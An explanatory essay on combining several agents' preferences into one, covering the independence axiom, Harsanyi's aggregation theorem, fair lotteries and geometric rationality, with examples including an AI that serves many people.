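# Combining Several Agents into One: Weighted Sums, Fair Bargaining and the Independence Axiom

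## Lotteries, the independence axiom and the problem of combining preferences

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a rational agent chooses under risk. It describes a decision-maker with a single set of preferences, but many decision-makers act for several parties at once. A government acts for citizens who disagree, a parent acts for two children, and an AI system may learn its behaviour from the ratings of people with different tastes. Some ways of combining the parties' preferences into those of one agent lead that agent to violate the theory's independence axiom, even when every party obeys it.

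Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, mention an example devised by the economist Mark Machina. A mother with one present and two children prefers drawing lots to simply giving the present to either child. Machina thinks her preference is rational, although expected utility theory cannot account for it.

### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a coin toss between two holidays. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The prizes of a lottery can also be lotteries, and the ordinary rules of probability then reduce the whole to a simple one. The theory starts from an agent's preferences between lotteries and places four conditions on them, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in roughly this way:

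- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is just as good as B.
- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B also prefers A mixed with any C to B mixed with the same C in the same proportion.

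John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four of these axioms, there is a function u, the agent's utility function, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. (A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the outcome's probability.) The converse also holds. Hänni (2023) points out in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem concerns only behaviour, so the agent need not work internally like a utility maximiser, or even have a concept of utility.

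An example shows how the proof works and how it uses independence. A traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We can give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. By continuity, some lottery between Amsterdam and Cardiff is just as good as Bangkok. If that lottery has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

The traveller is now offered a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. Bangkok and the 3/4 lottery are equally good, so by independence we can swap one for the other inside the coin toss without making the toss better or worse. After the swap, the traveller has a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise goes to Amsterdam, so the toss has a utility of 3/8. The same swap gives a utility of 3/4 × p for any chance p of Bangkok. Raising that chance from 0 to 10% therefore adds 0.075, and so does raising it from 90% to 100%, which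 is what it means for preferences to be linear in probability. Hänni's proof of the general theorem swaps every outcome for an equally good mixture of the best and worst outcomes, then ranks lotteries by their total chance of the best.

Without independence the swap may fail, and the last ten points before certainty may be worth more to the traveller than the first ten. Many people choose as if this were true. The best-known evidence is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version, a person first chooses between $2,400 for sure and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The second choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first case and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second. No utility function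 fits both choices. If u($0) is 0, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse.

People who choose this way usually explain that a 1% risk of nothing matters more when they could have had $2,400 for certain. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum essay, defends them and compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, an assumption that mathematicians later learned to do without. The essay notes that an agent that drops independence can still rank all lotteries consistently, and that several established theories describe such agents. One family of theories keeps only a weaker rule, betweenness, under which any mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either. The essay calls the other three axioms relatively uncontroversial, but philosophers also dispute completeness, since it is unclear that an agent must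 be able to compare, say, two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Still, independence is the axiom that turns a ranking of lotteries into the maximisation of an average.

### Why an expected utility maximiser never prefers to toss a coin

Machina's mother strictly prefers a lottery to each of the outcomes it might yield. Call this a preference for mixing. Two lines are enough to show that no expected utility maximiser has one:

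Suppose a lottery yields A with probability p and B otherwise, and u(A) is at least u(B). Then p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B) is at most p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(A), which equals u(A).

So the lottery is never better than A. The same holds for any number of outcomes, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. An expected utility maximiser may be indifferent between tossing a coin and picking a child, but cannot prefer the toss, as long as the outcomes record only who gets the present and not how the mother chose. The mother's preference for the toss also violates betweenness, so even some theories that allow Allais's choices rule out hers.

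### The units of utility

In the holiday example, the choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would be at 4, and the numbers would describe the same preferences. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b. Preferences over lotteries fix utilities only up to a choice of unit and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different units and zero points.

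This choice makes no difference for a single agent, but it can change the result when we add up the utilities of several. Suppose Ann prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam and Ben prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff. If we give each of them 1 for their favourite and 0 for the other city, the two cities tie with a total of 1 each. Now multiply Ben's utilities by 4 and add 1. Amsterdam wins by 5 to 2, although nobody's preferences have changed. The added constant raises both totals equally, so Amsterdam wins because of the multiplier, which Ben's preferences do not determine.

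Adding utilities therefore takes a further assumption about how much one unit of Ann's utility counts against one unit of Ben's. One option is to give each member a scale that runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Another is to judge who cares more. Agreement in preferences does not settle this either, because two people could rank every lottery identically while one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that it makes no sense to add different people's utilities, and he used only rankings in his theory of collective choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts.

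A related doubt concerns what the numbers measure even within one person. Mongin and Pivato consider someone who would rather have an even chance of $1,000 or nothing than $500 for sure. It follows that u($1,000) − u($500) is greater than u($500) − u($0). This inequality only restates the choice about the gamble, so it does not prove that the second $500 matters more to this person than the first. It reflects the person's attitude to risk, and we need further premises before we can treat it as a measure of how strongly the person wants the money, or of how much good the money would do. Such premises exist, and Mongin and Pivato think the fiercest critics jump from the point that these utilities might not measure strength of preference to the conclusion that they do not.

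### Unanimity before and after the uncertainty resolves

The Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, constrains a combined agent without comparing its members. It requires that if every member prefers one option to another, the combined agent does too. Fuller versions add that the combined agent is indifferent when all members are, and that if some members share a preference and the rest are indifferent, it adopts that preference.

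Under risk the principle comes in two forms. The ex ante form applies to members' preferences between lotteries, before anyone knows the outcome, and the ex post form applies to their preferences between the outcomes they actually get. Suppose two members can each have 4 units of utility for certain, or can toss a fair coin that gives 10 units to one of them and 0 to the other. Before the toss each expects 5 units, so both prefer the toss, and by the ex ante principle the combined agent must prefer it too. After the toss the winner prefers the result but the loser would rather have had the 4 units, so the ex post principle does not rank either result of the toss against 4 units each.

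The ex ante form is therefore the more demanding of the two. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi combined it with the four axioms to argue that a combined agent must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The ex ante form is also easier to challenge, since members with different beliefs may agree on a gamble only because each expects to win it. Arrow thought respect for unanimity was hardly debatable, except under a philosophy of systematically denying people what they want. Amartya Sen later showed that respect for unanimity can conflict with leaving each person a private sphere in which their own preferences prevail.

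### Two other conditions with a similar name

Von Neumann and Morgenstern never stated the independence axiom explicitly. Fishburn and Wakker (1995), in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*, report that the omission caused great confusion until Edmond Malinvaud cleared the matter up in 1952. The axiom had already appeared in print by then, first in 1950 in separate papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash.

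Nash (1950), *The Bargaining Problem*, has contributed to a second confusion because it contains two separate conditions that are now called independence. The first is about a single person, and is the independence axiom in the form of the swap above. Nash assumes that if A and B are equally desirable, so are their mixtures with the same C. The second is about two people who bargain. Nash assumes that if they would settle on a certain deal from a set of possible deals, they would settle on the same deal from any smaller set that still contains it. Later writers called this second assumption the "independence of irrelevant alternatives". It concerns the removal of options that nobody chose, and does not restrict how either bargainer ranks lotteries.

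Arrow used the same phrase for a different condition, which applies to a rule that turns many people's rankings into one collective ranking. If some people change their minds about B but everyone still ranks A against C as before, the collective ranking of A against C must stay the same. This condition does not involve lotteries. Arrow's example of a candidate who dies after the poll is confusing, because an option disappears but nobody changes their mind. That is closer to Nash's condition, and some scholars think Arrow confused two conditions.

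The difference matters because a rule can satisfy one condition and break another. Nash's solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two bargainers' gains, satisfies the condition about shrinking sets by construction. Nash remarks that where only one of the two can benefit, the fair bargain might be to let chance decide which. A combined agent that ranked options by the Nash product would prefer mixing, as the mother does, and so would violate the independence axiom.

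### From the parts to the whole

Three kinds of combined agent raise the problem. The most familiar is a group of people. Hänni's examples are a family, a country and the European Union acting for its member states. A single mind may also qualify, if we can describe it as a collection of sub-agents, parts with their own preferences. For instance, a person may have to decide on behalf of several future selves, or between moral theories when none is wholly convincing. The third kind is an AI system trained on several signals at once, such as comparisons made by many people or scores from several reward models (learned functions that rate a system's outputs during training). Such a system may act for many principals, the people or groups on whose behalf it makes decisions.

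Hänni warns that the formal results may not carry over smoothly to all of these. A moral theory may not have preferences of the required kind, and a whole mind may want things that it does not want on behalf of any of its parts.

A combined agent can violate the axioms even if every part satisfies them. The Marquis de Condorcet showed this for transitivity in 1785. Suppose one voter ranks three options in the order A, B, C, another in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but a majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and another prefers C to A. Independence can fail in a similar way. Each of the two children may be an expected utility maximiser who wants the present, while the mother who decides for them prefers to draw lots rather than give it to either child outright.

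Whether the whole *should* satisfy the axioms is harder to settle. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow had applied to groups a standard of rationality that belongs to individuals. Arrow later defended transitivity on the more practical ground that it keeps a group's choice from depending on the path taken to reach it. The argument over independence began in earnest in 1967, when Peter Diamond considered a benefit that can go to only one of two people. Diamond held that society should prefer giving each an equal chance to giving it to one of them outright, and concluded that expected utility theory should not bind society's choices. Harsanyi replied that whoever decides for society ought to meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Sen answered that this takes for granted what those standards are.

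## The case for a weighted sum of utilities

A combined agent that satisfies the four axioms has its own utility function. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) shows that if the agent also respects unanimity, this function must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Anyone who prefers another rule must therefore give up one of the axioms or let the agent overrule its members when they all agree.

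### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's condition about unanimity is a weak one, which later writers call Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the combined agent. In the form that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) give in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, the theorem runs roughly as follows:

Suppose that n members and a combined agent have preferences over the same lotteries, that all these preferences satisfy the four axioms, and that Pareto indifference holds. Let u₁, …, uₙ be any expected utility functions for the members, and U any such function for the combined agent. Then there are numbers w₁, …, wₙ and c such that U = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

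The constant c doesn't affect any choice. The weights could be negative, because Pareto indifference only applies when every member is indifferent. Hänni points out that an agent that maximised *minus* the sum of its members' utilities would also satisfy it. The fuller Pareto principle rules this out, because it also requires the combined agent to adopt any member's preference that no other member opposes. All the weights can then be positive. The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities, and the result can fail when members' beliefs differ.

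### A proof for two members

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof for two people that needs little more than coin tosses. To illustrate it with holidays, suppose Ann and Ben now travel separately, and both like Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. Each person's utility is 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff, and Bangkok has a utility of a for Ann and b for Ben. We write (Bangkok, Amsterdam) for the outcome in which Ann goes to Bangkok and Ben to Amsterdam. The combined agent's utility U is 0 if both go to Amsterdam and 1 if both go to Cardiff. We want to find U(Bangkok, Bangkok).

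1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, both travellers go to Bangkok on heads and both go to Amsterdam on tails. In the second, heads sends Ann to Bangkok and Ben to Amsterdam, and tails does the reverse. Either way, each traveller has an even chance of Bangkok and so is indifferent between the tosses. By Pareto, the combined agent is indifferent too.

2. Because the combined agent satisfies independence, its utility for a toss is the average of its utilities for the two results. The two averages must be equal, and U(Amsterdam, Amsterdam) is 0, so U(Bangkok, Bangkok) = U(Bangkok, Amsterdam) + U(Amsterdam, Bangkok).

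3. Ann is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability a and Amsterdam otherwise. If Ben goes to Amsterdam in any case, Ben is indifferent as well. By Pareto, the combined agent is then indifferent between (Bangkok, Amsterdam) and a lottery that gives (Cardiff, Amsterdam) with probability a and (Amsterdam, Amsterdam) otherwise. By independence, U(Bangkok, Amsterdam) = a × U(Cardiff, Amsterdam). In the same way, U(Amsterdam, Bangkok) = b × U(Amsterdam, Cardiff).

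It follows that U(Bangkok, Bangkok) = a × U(Cardiff, Amsterdam) + b × U(Amsterdam, Cardiff), which is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Ben's. Ann's weight is the value the combined agent places on sending Ann to the best city and Ben to the worst. If Ann's weight is 0.6, Ben's weight is 0.4, a is 3/4 and b is 1/2, then U(Bangkok, Bangkok) = 0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65.

A critic could object at step 1 or step 2. Someone who wants the two travellers to share the same fate will prefer the first toss in step 1, where neither ends up worse off than the other, and so rejects the ex ante Pareto principle. Machina's mother, who would rather toss a coin than pick a child, rejects step 2 because she values a toss between two unequal results more highly than the average value of those results.

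The proof also assumes that any holiday for Ann can go with any holiday for Ben. Harsanyi's proof relied on this kind of free recombination, but he made the assumption explicit only in 1992, after Michael Resnik had pointed it out. The assumption fails for a single indivisible present, which the two children cannot both have. The theorem holds without it, as Hänni's proof shows by treating each utility function as a list of numbers, one for each outcome. Suppose the combined agent's list were not a weighted sum of the members' lists plus a constant. Then it would have a nonzero component r at right angles to all the members' lists and to the list (1, 1, …, 1). If every outcome in a lottery is equally likely, shifting the probabilities slightly in the direction of r keeps their sum at 1 and leaves every member's expected utility unchanged, but raises the combined agent's. The combined agent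 would then prefer one lottery to another when every member is indifferent between them, which violates Pareto indifference.

### Where the weights come from

The theorem guarantees that weights exist but doesn't determine what they are. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, D'Aspremont and Mongin discuss two problems besides the possibility of negative weights. One is that the weights may not be unique. If Ann and Ben have identical utilities, only the total of their weights matters, so weights of 1 and 1 give the same ranking as 3 and −1. Once we have fixed all the utility scales, the weights are unique if, for each member, there is a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that member is not.

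The other problem is that the weights depend on the arbitrary units of each member's utilities. Sen objected that a real utilitarian rule would fix its weights independently of the utilities it adds up. D'Aspremont and Mongin answer this objection by applying the same rule to every utility scale that fits the members' preferences, building on Mongin (1994), *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. They then require anonymity, meaning that an outcome stays equally good if two members swap utility levels, and this makes the weights equal. But anonymity is only attractive if the same number represents the same level of welfare for both members, and somebody has to choose the scales that make this true.

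D'Aspremont and Mongin also prove that, if the combined agent ranks options only by the members' utility levels, independence holds exactly when two changes never affect the ranking. The first is adding a different constant to each member's utilities, and the second is multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number. An agent that satisfies this condition can compare Ann's gain with Ben's loss, but it cannot consider which of them is worse off to begin with, because the added constants could reverse that. A rule that always helps the worst-off member therefore violates independence.

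Harsanyi thought that we cannot avoid comparing different people's utilities. Someone who chooses rationally under uncertainty acts as if they assigned probabilities to events, even when they have little evidence. In the same way, Harsanyi argued, someone who satisfies the premises of the theorem acts as if they compared different people's utilities. A parent who gives Ann a weight of 0.6 and Ben 0.4 has made such a comparison, whether or not the parent could defend it. The forum post *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* objects that Harsanyi's theory needs both precise comparisons of welfare and known probabilities, and that we often have neither.

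### Is the sum utilitarian?

Harsanyi believed that the theorem justified utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should maximise the total of people's well-being. According to *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017), Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that even if Harsanyi had shown that overall good is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, he had not connected those utilities with well-being.

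Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the gap with a case in which each person's utility is the square root of their well-being. If two people have 5 units of well-being each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 units and the other has none, the sum is only about 3.2. Total well-being is the same in both cases, but Harsanyi's rule ranks the equal one higher. This is prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. The same square root makes each person cautious, so they would rather have 5 units for certain than toss a coin for 10 or nothing. Under Harsanyi's theorem, a combined agent that maximises a sum of utilities is exactly as averse to inequality in well-being as its members are to risk. It can therefore care about equal outcomes without breaking any axiom, though it still cannot have a preference for mixing.

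Weymark added that even the linear form is a matter of convention. If we squared everyone's (positive) utilities, the new numbers would still rank all lotteries in the same order. The combined agent would then add up the square roots of these numbers, although nobody's preferences had changed.

Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi by starting from a utilitarian who has never thought about risk and who ranks sure outcomes by adding up people's welfare, measured in some independent way. They assume that this utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries so that it satisfies the four axioms and Pareto indifference. Harsanyi's theorem then applies, so the ranking of sure outcomes is both a sum of welfare levels and a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. If people's welfare can vary independently, the two sums can agree everywhere only if each person's welfare is a linear function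 of that person's utility. The utilities therefore measure welfare after all, and any other agent that meets Harsanyi's conditions maximises a weighted sum of welfare. The weights may still be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin concede is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the utilitarian can extend the ranking, as the square-root case shows. A utilitarian who adds up well-being is indifferent between 5 units each and 10 for either person alone. By independence, the utilitarian must also be indifferent between 5 each and a coin toss over who gets the 10. But both people prefer 5 each to the toss, so by the Pareto principle the utilitarian should too. Anyone who thinks that people may reasonably be cautious about their own well-being must therefore reject the assumption and give up summing well-being, independence or the Pareto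 principle.

Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, reaches a similar result but interprets it less favorably. Economists have a second kind of utility function, which measures how strongly a person prefers one change to another without involving risk, and it has its own aggregation theorem. Hosoya proves that when both theorems apply, the two kinds of utility must coincide for every member. Since they seem to measure quite different things, Hosoya concludes that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss a third possibility, that well-being has no natural scale. We could then use choices under risk to define one, and the sum would be utilitarian by stipulation.

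Harsanyi had already reached the same formula with a different argument in 1953. In Mongin and Pivato's statement of his impartial observer theorem, an observer imagines having an equal chance of being each of the n members, with that member's preferences as well as their place in society. If the observer satisfies the four axioms and, when imagining being a particular member, ranks lotteries as that member does, then the observer must rank social options by the average of the members' utilities. Mongin and Pivato doubt that an observer who sets aside all their own preferences is still a definite person who could make the judgement. They also cite Prasanta Pattanaik's point that the result depends on the observer's own attitude to risk, so different observers could reach different rankings.

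An agent that maximises the sum satisfies the independence axiom whatever the sum measures, although what it measures matters a great deal for ethics.

### Must those who act for others satisfy the axioms?

The theorem assumes that the combined agent satisfies the axioms, so it cannot show that the agent should satisfy them. Harsanyi defended this premise in *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (1975), partly in response to Diamond's case for sharing out chances. He argued that someone who acts for others owes them at least the ordinary standards of rationality. A trustee who takes inconsistent gambles with a client's savings has failed in a duty, even though a person who does the same with their own savings may harm nobody else. In the paper's subtitle, Harsanyi asks whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", meaning the theory that rational agents maximise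 expected utility. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he called the theory's postulates "absolutely inescapable" for policy decisions.

Sen replied that this assumes what is in dispute. Everyone can agree that trustees should be rational, but the critics deny that rationality requires independence when the options affect several people. They claim that a preference for tossing a coin can be reasonable in such cases. I think Sen is right about the argument as it stands.

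 The trustee comparison has force only if breaking independence harms the people the agent serves, and that needs a separate argument.

### When the agent only nearly respects unanimity

Few real procedures will always follow a unanimous preference. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that Harsanyi's conclusion still holds approximately when the violations are small. Suppose that whenever every member likes x at least as much as y, the combined agent's utility for x is no more than a small amount ε below its utility for y. Nascimento proves that this condition holds if and only if some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with nonnegative weights plus a constant, is within ε/2 of the combined agent's utility for every lottery. Under mild technical conditions, the distance to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest violation.

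One of Nascimento's examples has three outcomes and two members. The first member wants outcome 1, the second wants to avoid it, and both are indifferent between outcomes 2 and 3. The combined agent gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 utilities of 0, α and 1. If α is 0.9, the agent prefers outcome 3 to outcome 2 by 0.1, although both members are indifferent. The nearest weighted sum gives the first member a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 0.9. After adding a constant of 0.05, this sum is within 0.05 of the agent's utility for every outcome. If α is 0, the best approximation is off by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is no better than giving every outcome a utility of 0.5.

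The size of ε is meaningful only relative to the scale of the combined agent's utilities, since doubling those utilities also doubles ε. Nascimento relaxes only the Pareto condition and still requires the combined agent to maximise expected utility exactly, so the result does not cover an agent that violates independence even slightly.

### An AI that serves many people

Alex Mennen brought the theorem into discussions of AI with the forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Such an AI has to combine the preferences of many people. Mennen assumes that every person and the AI satisfy the axioms, that the AI prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and that everyone agrees on at least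 one pair of options.

These assumptions imply Pareto indifference. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and everyone prefers C to D. Mix A with a tiny chance of C, and B with the same tiny chance of D. Everyone prefers the first mixture, so the AI does too, however small the chance. By continuity, the AI cannot prefer B to A. Swapping the roles of A and B shows that it cannot prefer A to B either.

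Mennen uses the theorem against people who want to add a term for equality to the AI's utility function. On Mennen's view, equality is good because people are averse to risk, and their utilities already reflect this. An extra term could lead the AI to make a choice that every person opposes. The argument works against an extra term, but one commenter replied that fairness may require something no utility function can express. If six people want an indivisible slice of pie, the fair thing is to roll a die, which requires the same preference for mixing that Machina's mother has. The commenter thought that most ways of combining preferences break the axioms in this way, and that this is "not inherently horrible".

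Mennen avoids Sen's charge of circularity by considering which rule the members would choose before they know what decisions will come up, rather than assuming that the AI should satisfy the axioms. Suppose that outcomes A, B and C give one member utilities of 0, 1 and 4, and the other 4, 1 and 0. The AI is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or between B and C. Maximising the lower of the two utilities leads to B in either case, which gives each member an expected utility of 1. Maximising the sum leads to A in the first case and C in the second, which gives each member an expected utility of 2, so both would prefer that rule.

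This is a good argument against applying a fair rule to one decision at a time, but a weaker one against a fair rule that ranks whole policies. The policy of choosing A in the first case and C in the second gives each member an expected 2, and every other policy leaves someone with less. A rule that maximises the lower of the two members' *expected* utilities would therefore choose this policy too. The AI would then have to carry it out even when a single decision looked unfair on its own.

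Another commenter raised a bargaining problem in which one agent wants to turn at least 90% of the universe into paperclips and another wants to do the same with staples. Without an AI they will fight, and each has a 30% chance of winning. The AI cannot choose paperclips or staples outright without leaving one agent worse off in expectation. An even lottery would give each agent a 50% chance, but no weighted sum of their utilities ranks that lottery above both of its possible outcomes.

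Commenters discussed getting around this by tossing the coin before building the AI. Each side has an even chance of winning, the winner's goal becomes the AI's utility function, and the finished AI satisfies all four axioms. The commenter who had raised the problem accepted that this works technically but found it unsatisfying, because the two sides have to pick the lottery themselves and the resulting AI has no preference for the lottery.

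## The case for fairness at the cost of independence

Critics of the weighted sum think an agent acting for several parties should sometimes prefer a coin toss between two outcomes to either outcome for certain, even though this means giving up the independence axiom.

### A fair chance for each of two people

In Diamond's example, a government can give an indivisible good to Ann or toss a fair coin between Ann and Ben:

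| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | Ann gets the good | Ben gets the good |
| Outright gift | Ann gets the good | Ann gets the good |

Suppose the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to whoever doesn't. The utilities then add up to 1 in every cell, so an equally weighted sum ranks the two policies as equal. Diamond preferred the toss because it gives Ben a "fair shake".

Machina's mother faces the same choice, and her case shows where independence fails. Suppose she would slightly rather give the present to her older child than to the younger, but would rather toss a coin than do either. Mixing each option half and half with a gift to the older child leaves the gift to the older child unchanged and turns the gift to the younger into the coin toss. Independence therefore requires her to prefer the outright gift to the older child over the toss, but she prefers the toss.

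The idea that drawing lots is fair has a long history. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, recall the trial of a sailor named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the crew should have picked the victims by lot, because this puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. An expected utility maximiser can value protection against partiality like any other effect of drawing lots. The equal footing is a bigger problem for the independence axiom, because it would be a reason to draw lots even if the crew were incapable of favouritism.

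An agent that accepts this reason can keep most of expected utility theory. Epstein and Segal retain the other three axioms and the Pareto principle, and replace independence with two conditions:

- Preference for mixing: if the combined agent is indifferent between two lotteries, but some members prefer one and some the other, then an even mixture is better than either.
- Mixture symmetry: if the agent is indifferent between two lotteries, it does not matter which of them gets the larger share of a mixture. One third of X with two thirds of Y is as good as two thirds of X with one third of Y.

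Epstein and Segal prove that such an agent ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of its members' expected utilities. The simplest version treats all members alike and gives each lottery a score of m² − Kv, where m is the average of the members' expected utilities, v is their variance, and K is a positive number that measures how much the agent cares about equality. If K were 0, the agent would just maximise the sum. In Diamond's example, m is 1/2 for both policies, but v is 1/4 for the outright gift and 0 for the toss, so the agent prefers the toss.

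### Alice and Bob choose a city

The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant has proposed a similar rule, called geometric rationality. A geometric average multiplies numbers together and takes a root, so the geometric average of 4 and 9 is 6. A geometrically rational agent scores a lottery in two steps:

1. Calculate each member's expected utility in the ordinary way.
2. Take the geometric average of the results across members, possibly with more weight on some members than on others.

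The score is E₁^w₁ × … × Eₙ^wₙ, where Eᵢ is member i's expected utility and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With only one member, this is ordinary expected utility. With equal weights, the score ranks lotteries in the same order as the unweighted product of expected utilities, which is the Nash product if each member's utility is zero at the disagreement point.

Garrabrant illustrates the rule with a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are choosing a city to live in for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job offer in California, which would be much the best outcome for Bob and no better than Boston for Alice. Garrabrant tells the story without utilities, but these ones fit it:

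| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

If California is not an option, the couple choose Boston, by 0.18 to 0.12. Now suppose there is an 80% chance of the job offer, and they will accept it if it comes. They have to decide where to go if it doesn't.

With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.36 and Bob expects 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84, and the product is 0.302. With Boston as the fallback, Alice expects 0.30 and Bob 0.92, and the product is 0.276. The couple therefore choose Atlanta. They prefer Boston to Atlanta, but prefer Atlanta to Boston when each is mixed with California in the same proportion, which violates independence.

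More generally, let p be the chance of an offer. The product of utilities for the Atlanta plan minus the product for the Boston plan is 0.06 × (1 − p) × (4p − 1), so a couple maximizing the product switch from Boston to Atlanta when p passes 25%. If they maximize the sum instead, they prefer Boston for any p below 100%, because its sum is higher by 0.1 × (1 − p). At p = 80%, the sums are 1.22 for Boston and 1.20 for Atlanta.

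Garrabrant's explanation is that Bob already does very well in the 80% of cases where they move to California, so it is fair for Alice to get her choice in the rest. The calculation supports this. For two members, the product equals the square of their average minus the square of half the gap between them, which is Epstein and Segal's score with K equal to 1. Boston gives the higher average with or without the job. Without the job, Boston also has the smaller gap (0.3, against 0.4 for Atlanta). With an 80% chance of the job, the gap is 0.62 if Boston is the fallback and 0.48 if Atlanta is. This difference outweighs Boston's slightly higher average, so Atlanta has the higher product.

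With the same numbers, a guaranteed job in California scores 0.300, and an 80% chance of it with Atlanta as the fallback scores 0.302. So the couple would rather take a 20% risk of losing the job than be sure of it, because certainty leaves Alice with 0.3 and no chance of anything better. Anyone who finds the mother's preference reasonable has some reason to accept the couple's too. But the couple's is harder to defend, because they would risk losing a city they rank far above the alternative, while the mother tosses a coin between two nearly equal claims.

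The example also depends on the assumption that Bob cannot compensate Alice. Suppose he could transfer utility to her one for one, perhaps by doing more of the housework. They could then make Boston the fallback and have Bob give up 0.07 in expectation, leaving Alice with 0.37 and Bob with 0.85. This is better for both than 0.36 and 0.84. When members can transfer utility at a fixed rate, a couple who maximise the product will choose the cities with the highest total utility and then share the gains. We should therefore expect this kind of violation mainly where the stakes are large or indivisible and compensation is difficult.

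If the offer doesn't come, Garrabrant's couple go to Atlanta as planned. Whether anyone can exploit them depends on whether they keep to that plan. Garrabrant thinks a single person with several kinds of preferences may reasonably behave the same way.

### Does a fuller description of the outcomes rescue the axiom?

A natural reply is that the story describes the outcomes too coarsely. Living in Atlanta after a failed job application differs from living there when there was never any job. If the couple's utility function can depend on whether the offer came, they can prefer Boston in one situation and Atlanta in the other without violating independence.

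This would account for the two choices in the story, but it fails as soon as we vary the probability. If the chance of an offer is 10%, the product favours Boston as the fallback, by 0.192 to 0.160. If the chance is 80%, it favours Atlanta. The fallback only matters when no offer comes, so both decisions are between the same two outcomes, "Atlanta, no offer" and "Boston, no offer". For any fixed utility function u, the expected utility of the Atlanta plan minus that of the Boston plan is

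(1 − p) × [u(Atlanta, no offer) − u(Boston, no offer)].

The sign of this expression is the same for every p less than 1, so no fixed utility function can produce both choices. The couple care about how likely the offer was beforehand, as well as whether it came.

A stronger version of the reply makes the fair procedure itself part of the outcome. This version is especially tempting in Diamond's example, where Mongin and Pivato show that the preference for a coin toss violates statewise dominance as well as independence. Statewise dominance is the principle that a policy is at least as good as another if its result is at least as good in every possible state of the world. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the good whether the policy is to follow the toss or to give it to her outright. If it lands tails, the first policy gives the good to Ben and the second gives it to Ann, and these results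 are equally good if we treat the two people alike. By dominance, the policies must then be equally good. Decision theorists generally find dominance compelling, and many theories that drop independence keep it. *Fairness and risk attitudes* also concludes that anyone who values a fair shake in Diamond's sense must be prepared to violate dominance.

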